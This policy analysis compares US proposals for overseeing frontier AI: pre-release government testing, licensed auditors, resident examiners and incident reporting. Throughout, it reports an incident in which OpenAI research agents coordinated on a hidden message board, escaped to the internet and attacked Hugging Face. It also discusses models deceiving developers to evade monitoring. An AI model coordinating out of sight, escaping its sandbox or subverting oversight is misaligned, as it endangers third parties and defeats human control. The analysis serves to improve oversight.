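The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of Trump, concludes that the program is voluntary in name only. Its account of GPT-5.6 relies on OpenAI's own announcement, so there is little doubt that the government asked and the company agreed. The think tank infers that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI also sells to the government and may have wanted to keep a good customer. Whatever OpenAI's motive, section 3(c) offers developers limited reassurance if the government can use a different law to take a model off the market.

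The agencies finished the detailed framework by their August 1 deadline and showed it to industry on August 4. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Mills learned some of the contents from people at the briefings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. During a review, models would be kept in high-security storage, with restricted access and detailed logs of who used them. Several officials, rather than one agency, would carry out the review. The White House reportedly encouraged companies to share models close to release instead of early versions.

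If officials wait until a model is nearly finished, they test roughly what customers will get, but the developer then has the least time to act on a serious finding.

Outsiders still know little about how the program works. The framework had still not been published in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The administration's latest published commitments concern company controls rather than government tests. On December 3 it met the companies that signed the September accord, and they agreed on dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal safeguards (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

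### Three bills that would make cooperation compulsory

Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley responded to the order by asking Congress to pass a bill he had written with Richard Blumenthal. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which the two senators introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department set up a testing program within 90 days and run it for seven years. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the model.

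The department's tests would look for several kinds of danger, including threats to critical infrastructure, deception by a model, and loss of control, which covers a system that acts "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators." Testers would have to try at least as hard as real attackers to defeat a model's safeguards. Each developer would get a report on the risks the testers found. Within 360 days, the department would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options up to nationalizing the development of superintelligence.

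The bill sets no passing score and no deadline for a test. A developer that takes part and supplies what the department asks for can release its model, but the bill does not define taking part. If the department decided that a developer had to complete every test, it could delay a release even though it has no formal power to veto one. *Review* (2025), on the security law blog Chemical Facility Security News, called the arrangement de facto regulation because the information requests are backed by heavy fines.

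The testing bill in Senator Mark Warner's July package is the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), or Secure AI Act. It would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 calendar days before release. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the evaluations used to decide which capabilities make a model dangerous enough for the bill to cover. Five agencies would choose the board's government members, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI companies. Members would need security clearances.

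Under Warner's bill, the NSA would share guidance that the developer could ignore, and the agency could not block a release. The bill also has no rule for tests that are unfinished after 21 days and no process for disputes over the results, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The firm described the bill as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal license.

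Its fine applies when a developer fails to give the NSA access on time, but it then runs for every day the model is on sale without the NSA's guidance. The testing provisions set no deadline for that guidance, so a developer that handed over its model a week late could keep paying until the NSA finished. Before suing, the Attorney General must give the developer seven days to give the NSA access and withdraw the model, but a developer that had published the model's weights could not withdraw it.

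Of the three bills, only Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would generally make the NSA's recommendations binding. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the agency the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take up to 30 more. The developer could release the model once it had carried out the NSA's recommendations, or if the government missed its deadline. A substantially modified model would need another review.

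| Measure | Testing agency | Clock | Power to stop a release | If testing is late | Minimum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None | Developer may release | None | White House |
| Secure AI Act | NSA | At least 21 days before release | None; guidance is voluntary | No rule, and nothing holds back the release | $100,000 a day | U.S. Senate |
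| American AI Security Act | NSA | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Yes, in general, until the developer follows recommendations | Developer may release | Not given in MeriTalk's account | MeriTalk |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | None | Only over developers that refuse to take part | No rule | $1 million a day | U.S. Senate |

The minimum fines are small for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in February was reported at an annual rate of $14 billion, or about $38 million a day. Warner's minimum would be about 0.25% of that daily revenue, and Hawley's about 2.6%. A court could impose more, but a developer that wanted to launch a month before its rivals might still decide that the minimum was worth paying.

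### Delay for the people who need the model

Government testing can delay access for the defenders it is supposed to help. Under the order, trusted partners get access only after the government's 30 days, so a bank on the list has to wait too. The NCSC estimates that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months. If defenders have four months before criminals can download an equally capable model, a 30-day review takes a quarter of that time. Gottheimer's full 60 days would take half, and Warner's 21 days about a sixth.

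Those fractions assume that the developer would otherwise have released the model on the first day of the review. In practice, developers spend weeks testing the model themselves and preparing to serve customers, and Sacks argued that officials can do their review at the same time. GPT-5.6 gives his view some support, since a few partners had the model immediately and the administration cleared a wider launch within 12 days. But one case can't show how long a review would take if the testers found something serious.

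Warner's bill would let operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that make their software, go to a secure NSA test-bed during the waiting time before a new model's release and see what it could do to their systems. A county hospital probably has nobody to send, but its patient-record software supplier might find the flaws in that software.

Frequent updates are a harder problem. AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra about five months after OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6. Gottheimer's bill would require a new review after each substantial modification, and a change that made a model safer might count as one. A developer that found a way around its model's safeguards could then have to wait up to 60 days to release a fix. The Commerce Department could avoid this by exempting urgent safety fixes in its regulations.

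### Too few testers

The government may not have enough qualified people to do this testing. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April the center hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

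The bills would assign testing to larger agencies. The NSA has people who know how to break into networks, and the Energy Department's national laboratories already run supercomputers and handle classified work. But Hawley's bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News noted, so the laboratories would have to take staff from other projects.

The effect of a shortage of testers depends on whether developers can release a model once the review deadline passes. Suppose an agency has one team that needs 30 days for each model, and five developers each submit four covered models a year. The team can review about 12 of the 20. If developers can release after the deadline, about eight models a year reach the public without a completed review. If they have to wait, about eight models are in the queue at the end of the first year, and the developer at the back waits about eight months.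 A second team would solve the problem under either rule, so the agency's budget matters as much as its legal powers.

### The comparison with new drugs

Hassett's comparison implies a stricter system than any of these measures would create. For most new drugs, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide within about ten months of accepting the application, and the maker cannot start selling just because the FDA misses that date. The AI bills put the burden of proof on the government instead of the company, so officials would have to find a problem before the deadline. If they found one, only Gottheimer's bill would let them delay the release.

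Gottheimer's bill looks more like American drug law before 1962. Under a 1938 statute, a maker could sell a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180. From 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. Abroad, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress ended automatic clearance and required the FDA's approval. The NSA might use Kelsey's method, so the regulations would need to specify whether incomplete information pauses the review period.

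Drug-style approval would fit AI poorly in some ways. Drug trials are a reasonable guide because patients who take the drug later usually resemble those in the trials, but an attacker who uses an AI model will look for whatever its testers missed. An AI model can also change after approval, through an update or when a customer connects it to new tools, while a pill stays the same. A developer could challenge a veto in court by arguing that publishing software is a form of speech, and would have a much stronger case than a drug maker.

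But people harmed by a drug have usually chosen to take it on a doctor's advice, while a hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack may never have bought the model. Customers have little reason to pay extra for a model that is less dangerous to others, so developers have less commercial reason to test for such harm. This supports some kind of outside check, though not necessarily one that copies the FDA.

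The AP draws a different comparison, with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. Crash tests can influence buyers because anyone can read the scores. Hospitals and banks have nothing similar for AI models because CAISI has stayed silent and the framework is unpublished.

### Secrecy and favoritism

Officials have a good reason to keep some of the tests secret, because a detailed public benchmark for hacking could help attackers measure and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. That risk justifies hiding the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but not the procedure, the deadlines or the way the government chooses trusted partners. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process.

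Keeping the review framework unpublished favors large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that many open-source developers did not see the framework in advance and that a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish it. Smaller developers would have to decide whether to join a program whose terms they have not seen. Open-weight models fall outside the program for now, but a small company with a strong closed model would still be at a disadvantage.

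Choosing partners also gives officials power over competitors. A company that gets a strong model a month early can repair its products first, or study what the model can do. Mondaq found no criteria in the order for choosing partners. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials could use the provision against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic is already in such a conflict. The Defense Department labeled it a supply chain risk shortly before the release of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has sued over the label. None of this proves that officials have favored anyone under the framework, but so little of the framework is public that other companies can't rule out favoritism.

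Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability and updated over time, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. That would give smaller developers fair warning without showing criminals the test questions. Warner's bill would provide a partial remedy by creating a registry of frontier models and letting developers contest the need to register, but it would not let them challenge the NSA's findings.

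### What tests can miss

Testing a model before release is better at measuring what it can do than at predicting how often it will misbehave. GPT-6 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy network were enough to show that it could break into such a network. But if a model ignores its instructions on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no failures (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.9). If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will ignore its instructions about 100 times daily.

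Longer tests would help, but testers need more tasks to find rarer failures. The tests also have to resemble real use, including the customer's tools, other agents and long working sessions. Even capability tests can underestimate a model, as AISI warned about its own results. Concluding that a model is safe because a 30-day review found no problems assumes that the testers tried hard enough.

The bills deal with this to different degrees. Warner's definition covers models that people could make dangerous by modifying them, so an evaluation has to consider more than the version on sale. Gottheimer's bill would repeat the review after major changes. Hawley's would let the Energy Department examine a model throughout the life of the program, including during training. Testing under any of the three bills could not show in advance how every customer's agent would behave, but it could still give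 hospitals and banks warning that a new model can break into networks like theirs.

### Whether the tests would have caught the July breach

Most of these rules would not have applied to the breach of Hugging Face, because the agents were running in OpenAI's internal tests and the deadlines in the order and in Warner's bill are counted back from a planned release. Gottheimer's review also takes place before a release or deployment, so it would have covered the July tests only if Commerce's rules counted internal use as deployment. The government was paying close attention to OpenAI at the time. Axios reported on July 8 that GPT-5.6 had been cleared. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet the same day, three days before they attacked Hugging Face.

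Hawley's bill comes closest. Its duties begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run, so the Energy Department could have asked for the research model months before anyone considered selling it. This assumes the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The agents' behavior also fits the bill's definition of loss of control.

A government test might still have missed it. The agents went furthest with large budgets, unsolved tasks and a shared message board. A tester who ran one agent at a time on solvable tasks would probably have seen little of this. To catch it, testers would have had to run hundreds of agents for days on the kind of shared systems OpenAI used.

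Doing that would have been risky too, because the breach began in a test of hacking ability. Anthropic and AISI have also made mistakes setting up such tests. Government testers who turn off a model's safeguards and ask it to break into computer systems need a sandbox at least as strong as the developer's. The storage rules and access logs that Mills describes protect the weights from thieves, but they do not stop an agent from escaping the sandbox on its own.

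The most useful part of Hawley's bill for a case like this may be a less prominent provision that has the Energy Department use its test results to recommend ways to contain models. If the department had warned every developer that agents could reach the internet through a shared software store, OpenAI might have closed that route. But the recommendations would not be binding, and OpenAI already had a warning from its own staff, who saw the message board in May.

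## Safety plans, outside auditors and resident examiners

OpenAI's agents left messages for each other for about ten weeks before the company traced the Hugging Face attack to them in July. A test of the finished model shortly before release would probably have missed this, but an outsider checking the company continuously would have had a better chance of catching it. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to private organizations licensed by the government. The advocacy group ARI, which found the bill too lenient, would station federal examiners inside the companies, as regulators do at large banks. Some AI executives prefer an industry body like the one that polices stockbrokers.

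### The safety plan and the yearly audit

Many companies already publish safety plans. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them, from developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from suppliers such as Amazon and Nvidia. The plans typically name the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the protection its weights would then need and the limits on its release. But a company can change its plan whenever it likes. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported.

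The July text of the FRONTIER Act, released by Lori Trahan's office, would require large developers to publish a safety plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework, and follow it. The plan would have to explain how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the weights and responds to incidents. The Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment. A developer could weaken its plan without anyone's approval as long as the plan still met those requirements, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days.

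Each year the developer would also hire an outside auditor to check whether the developer had substantially followed the plan. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor would report any material departures from the plan and examine the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

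An audit like this is only as demanding as the plan. If a plan promises two days of cyber testing for every new model, a developer that tests for two days will pass, even if most experts would want two months. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* therefore lists safety standards "not set by developers alone" among its minimum conditions for a federal law. The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem through the Under Secretary's minimum requirements and a second, tougher review for the largest developers.

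### From license to corrective action

An independent verification organization would judge whether a developer's plan and practices are good enough and whether the developer follows them. Only very large developers would need one, roughly five according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post on the bill.

An organization that wants a license must show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry. It must also submit a plan describing the tests it would use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would decide on corrections, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary can grant the license only after finding every part of the plan adequate, and must revoke it if the organization loses its independence or its methods become obsolete.

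The first report could arrive more than two years after the bill became law. Suppose the bill had become law on March 1, 2027. The licensing rules would be due by August 28. If the first organization received its license on January 1, 2028, developers would have until January 1, 2029, to hire a licensed organization, and the first report could arrive as late as July 2029. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks models can complete would double about six times between enactment and the first report.

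Once at work, the organization can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those for models that the developer uses only internally. It must report at least every six months. Suppose it finds that a developer isn't monitoring the messages its agents send each other, and recommends that it start. If the report is dated March 1, the bill sets this timetable:

| Deadline | Who acts | What happens |
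|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Verification organization | Sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| March 15 | Developer | Tells the organization in writing what it has done or will do |
| March 22 | Verification organization | Gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate |
| March 31 | Developer | Sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the opinion, and publishes a redacted report |

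If the opinion is negative, the next step is less clear. The bill's penalties cover a developer that fails to hire an organization, give it access, or file and publish the required documents, but not expressly one that files everything on time and refuses to fix the problem. The Under Secretary could close this gap through the rules the bill calls for on when corrective action is mandatory. If the organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can issue an emergency order.

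Between its six-monthly reports, the organization must report any new information that undermines an earlier conclusion within seven days, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time. These provisions could have mattered at OpenAI, because a report due every 26 weeks has only about a 38% chance of falling within a given ten-week period. Much would have depended on whether anyone told the reviewers about the message board.

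### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The organization's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model is likely to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected loss is 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails. The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, because no such disaster has happened. The bill also gives no way to compare deaths with dollars.

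Read literally, the test doesn't require a developer to take every worthwhile precaution either. Suppose a $50 million filter would cut the 1% chance to 0.1%. It would reduce the expected loss by $4.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would strongly favor it. But the model's benefits already exceeded its risk without the filter, so the developer could argue that its mitigation was acceptable. The test would also allow a very useful model to carry more risk than a mediocre one. Most of the benefits would go to the developer and its customers, while the losses could fall on hospital patients who had never used the model.

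A stricter test that required developers to rule out catastrophe would in effect ban every highly capable model. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill the most promising proposal to date, partly because it licenses reviewers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. That flexibility is valuable while methods are changing quickly. Lawmakers could fix the weakness in the benefits test by, for instance, also requiring any precaution whose expected benefit clearly exceeds its cost.

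### From the June draft to the November rewrite

The verification organizations first appeared in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would license them. According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), their audits were meant to find critical safety incidents, and developers would have to report any potential hazard they found. The July bill moved licensing to the new Under Secretary and broadened the audits to assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

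AI safety groups disagreed about the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action thought doing without the organizations was riskier than relying on them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported another safety group's complaint that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI." J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the rules were "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

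Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's November rewrite would add audits of recursive self-improvement. Auditors would first need to know what that term covers. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it includes using a coding agent to improve a training system, or letting an agent run experiments and pick the best results. Lorica is skeptical of new regulation in general, but anyone drafting the audit rules would have to answer these questions.

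Other lawmakers are working on alternatives. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu is drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington has a framework, and Mark Warner has a bill from October, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

### Examiners inside the company

Federal bank regulators assign permanent teams to the largest banks, and some examiners work in the banks' own buildings. They read internal reports, question managers and test samples of the bank's work. They rate the bank from 1 to 5 in areas such as capital, management and liquidity, and give it written findings with deadlines for fixing the problems. The ratings and findings are confidential. Examiners can escalate if the bank doesn't respond. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until the bank fixed its controls, and lifted the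 limit in 2025.

ARI's *Governing Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would apply a similar system to AI. The government would set binding standards, and its examiners would check that each developer followed them. Private verifiers would assist only once there was a market for them that could resist capture, in which a regulator or reviewer comes to serve the companies it oversees. The FRONTIER Act would use private verifiers from the start.

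*The Frontier Scenario*, ARI's fictional account of a year at a company called Unicorn AI, describes how resident examiners could work. A team of 10 to 12 examiners has access to test results and to records of who raised which concern with whom. They don't approve research or product decisions. They know what is normal for the company, so if a test that used to take six weeks suddenly takes two, they can ask why.

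A separate federal team tests each new model before the company uses it internally. In the story, this team finds that the model's hacking ability exceeds a threshold in Unicorn's own safety plan. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond. The plan requires Unicorn to stop using the model internally until it has added safeguards. The story ends well because ARI wrote it to illustrate its proposal. A real company might dispute the test or write a plan with a higher threshold.

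The comparison with banks is strongest when the problem is a company's behavior. An examiner at OpenAI who read the records of both the staff who saw the message board in May and the leaders who handled the July 5 incident might have connected the two. The leading AI developers, like the biggest banks, are also few enough for the government to watch each one closely.

But bank examiners have standard accounts and decades of bank failures to learn from. They also have power over the charter that a national bank needs to operate. AI companies don't need a charter, but Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants to require one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, under which Congress itself would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and executives would certify compliance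 every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework also covers matters other than safety, including union representation and ownership.

Even at a chartered company, finding a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but did not force it to correct them quickly enough.

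Staffing would also be difficult. If each examiner cost $300,000 a year, including overhead, placing 12 at each of five companies would cost $18 million, nearly twice CAISI's budget. That is cheap compared with the possible losses, but AI companies could offer the best examiners several times their government salaries. Political interference is another risk. The administration is in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and resident examiners would have access to the company's most sensitive records. Any law that created these positions would need to limit what examiners could pass on to other agencies.

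### Hazard levels from biology and nuclear safety

A November 2026 document, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, combines resident examiners with hazard levels borrowed from nuclear and biological safety. It is unclear who issued it. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act that month in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but similar timing and subject matter don't establish that the framework and the outline are the same text.

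Biology laboratories use four safety levels. At level 1, staff take ordinary precautions with microbes that rarely make healthy people ill. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed rooms with filtered air. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories according to how far the harm from an accident could spread. In both systems, the classification determines the precautions.

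In an AI version of biosafety levels, a model that can only help write ordinary software might need little protection, while one that can break into a defended network might need tightly guarded weights, vetted customers and constant monitoring. Anthropic's policy already uses AI Safety Levels modeled on the biological ones. The main advantage is that developers know in advance what each level will require.

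Deciding which level a model belongs in is difficult. A virus behaves much the same in any laboratory, but a model may become more dangerous when someone connects it to better tools or gives it a larger computing budget. AISI's results for the same model varied with the test conditions. Examiners would therefore have to reclassify models after release, and a developer with a product on the market would have strong reasons to resist a higher level.

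### An industry regulator on the model of FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, nonprofit body that oversees American stockbrokers. Nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong to it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its members fund it through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

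Demis Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI in the summer of 2026, and Altman, Musk and Nadella praised the idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. Treasury Secretary Bessent has reportedly discussed it.

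Such a body could pay more than the government and hire people who understand frontier models. It could also change its rules faster than Congress can amend a law. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm has much control over its budget, but an AI version might have only five major members. If they paid equal fees, each would provide a fifth of its income. A rule against one company's practices would also come from a body that its direct competitors helped fund and run.

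FINRA's history shows why such a body needs government oversight. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to enforce its rules against dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, and forced it to reform. Federal courts now also limit what a private regulator can do alone. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI regulator modeled on FINRA would need a government agency like the SEC above it, with enough experts to recognize when the industry body was being too lenient.

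Ramzanali and Lenhart instead want a new expert agency that would handle safety testing along with competition and data protection, because laws written for a few frontier companies would leave the surrounding technology markets unregulated. Creating such an agency is a much larger project than passing a safety bill and would probably take longer to get through Congress.

### What the companies have offered

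The Associated Press reports that the White House accord of September 2026 commits its six signatories to using internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that missed the hiring dates agreed on December 3 would face embarrassment but no fine.

Amodei went further in his September essay, committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to an ANI report that month. In a second essay, on November 30, Amodei proposed requiring this by law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes evaluators with "employee-like access," along with mandatory risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models. Such evaluators could see much of what a resident examiner would. Without a law, the company could choose them, limit their work and end the arrangement.

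OpenAI and Anthropic have also published broader plans. OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would have large developers hire an independent auditor every year and let CAISI test their models before release, but they could release a model whatever CAISI found. Khan's (2026) critique of the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and written for the Institute for Security and Technology, contrasts this with Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests.

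Anthropic's later draft bill has a weaker version of that power. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and report any imminent danger of the listed kinds within 72 hours.

| Approach | Who checks the developer | Who chooses the checker | Legal force | Source |
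|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Outside auditor | Developer | Binding if enacted | Lori Trahan's office |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment | Licensed verification organization | Developer, among license holders | Binding if enacted | Lori Trahan's office |
| ARI blueprint | Resident federal examiners | Government | Binding if enacted | ARI |
| FINRA model | Industry body | Not settled | Not settled | Claims Journal |
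| White House accord | Internal and external auditors | Developer | Voluntary | Associated Press |
| OpenAI blueprint | Yearly outside auditor, plus CAISI tests | Developer, for the audit | Binding if enacted | Khan |
| Anthropic draft bill | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Not given in Baker Botts' account | Binding if enacted | Baker Botts |

### Who hires the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose and pay its own verification organization. There are about five possible clients, so an organization that worked for two of them might depend on each for half its income, and could lose one by writing a harsh report. Financial auditors have had the same conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid the company's losses.

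The best evidence on auditor independence comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared pollution auditors whom the factories chose and paid with auditors assigned at random. The researchers paid the assigned auditors from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they inspected then polluted less. Judging an AI model is much harder than measuring pollution, but the incentives are similar. The Under Secretary could assign verification organizations to developers and pay them from a fee on the industry, though the July text doesn't provide for this.

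It does have other protections. Each organization must disclose its funding and certify that it has no conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report each year on whether the organizations are really independent. An organization loses its license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That exception rewards thorough reviewers, but it also gives reviewers a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to spot.

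Lawsuits would add little pressure to do careful work. The bill protects a licensed organization from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Without some protection, few organizations would accept the work, since one mistake could cost them billions of dollars. But with this protection, the main penalty for careless work is losing the license, and a regulator with only two or three licensed organizations would hesitate to revoke one's license.

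ARI prefers to start with government examiners for this reason. Khan also argues that, with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from nothing. Examiners can be captured as well, particularly if they hope to work for the companies they examine. To address this, banking law bars many senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their agency. A similar rule for AI would make sense, although it could make hiring examiners harder.

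### Trade secrets and weights

Auditors need to see some of the information that companies guard most closely. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets and private records at risk. An organization that reviewed several rival developers would also be an obvious target for spies. In April, unauthorized users reached Claude Mythos through an outside vendor, which shows the danger of giving more people access.

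The July bill lets developers require the yearly auditor to work on their premises and lets them restrict note-taking and copying. Security rules for verification organizations must be narrow, and the organizations must report any limits on their access. Assessment reports are exempt from public-records requests.

Developers can also remove sensitive material from published reports. Khan criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for letting a company write its safety report and then decide what to withhold, under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything." The FRONTIER Act is better because officials who think a verification report contains too many redactions can ask the Under Secretary to examine the full version and rule within 30 days. The bill is less clear about the yearly audit. Under one passage, the developer sends the Under Secretary a redacted copy, but another requires an unredacted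 copy of anything published with redactions.

### The lack of agreed tests

AI auditors have no equivalent of the published accounting rules that accountants use to check a company's books. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report by researchers from universities, think tanks and testing groups, concludes that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are becoming harder to oversee.

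Khan finds no agreed method for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, or even the better-studied cyber and biological risks. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop methods together with the companies it tests. Those companies have the expertise, but they would be helping to design their own tests. Khan adds that if Congress displaced state laws before the tests and assessors existed, there could be a period with no working rules.

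Under the FRONTIER Act, each verification organization would propose its own tests, so two organizations could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A developer could then hire the more lenient one. The Under Secretary could prevent much of this by setting strict minimum requirements for assessments, but would have only 180 days to write them.

ARI's fictional account describes a more concrete way to monitor self-improvement. Every quarter, Unicorn reports how much of its research computing runs without human direction and how much of the resulting work a person reviews. The resident examiners make their own estimates, and a large gap between the two sets of figures prompts questions. An auditor could check these numbers, though they wouldn't show whether the company's models were safe.

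The White House has kept its framework for voluntary model reviews confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework. Even a version without the classified cyber tests could give auditors a common starting point.

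## Incident reports and orders to restrict or shut down a model

No federal rule required OpenAI to tell the government in May, when its staff saw agents trading messages, or in July, when it found that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Several bills would make developers report such incidents within days. Two of them would also let a cabinet secretary order a developer to restrict a model or shut it down.

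### What counts as an incident

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, released by Lori Trahan's office, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights (exfiltration means copying them out of the company's systems);
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of such model";
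- a model "using deceptive techniques against its frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

Only the item on catastrophic harm requires that harm has already happened. A developer would have to report stolen weights, a loss of control or a deceptive model even if nobody had been harmed, although deception counts only if it also shows that the risk of a catastrophe has grown. The bill does not define "loss of control." Developers will file reports often if the phrase covers any agent that gets out of its sandbox, but they may never file one if it covers only a model that nobody can stop.

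The harm item can leave out even deadly attacks on hospitals. The invented attack on 12 hospitals killed 10 people and caused $150 million in damage, far below the bill's thresholds for a catastrophe. The criminal also kept control of the agent and stole no weights, so the developer would probably not have to report the attack, even if it learned that its model had shut down the hospitals.

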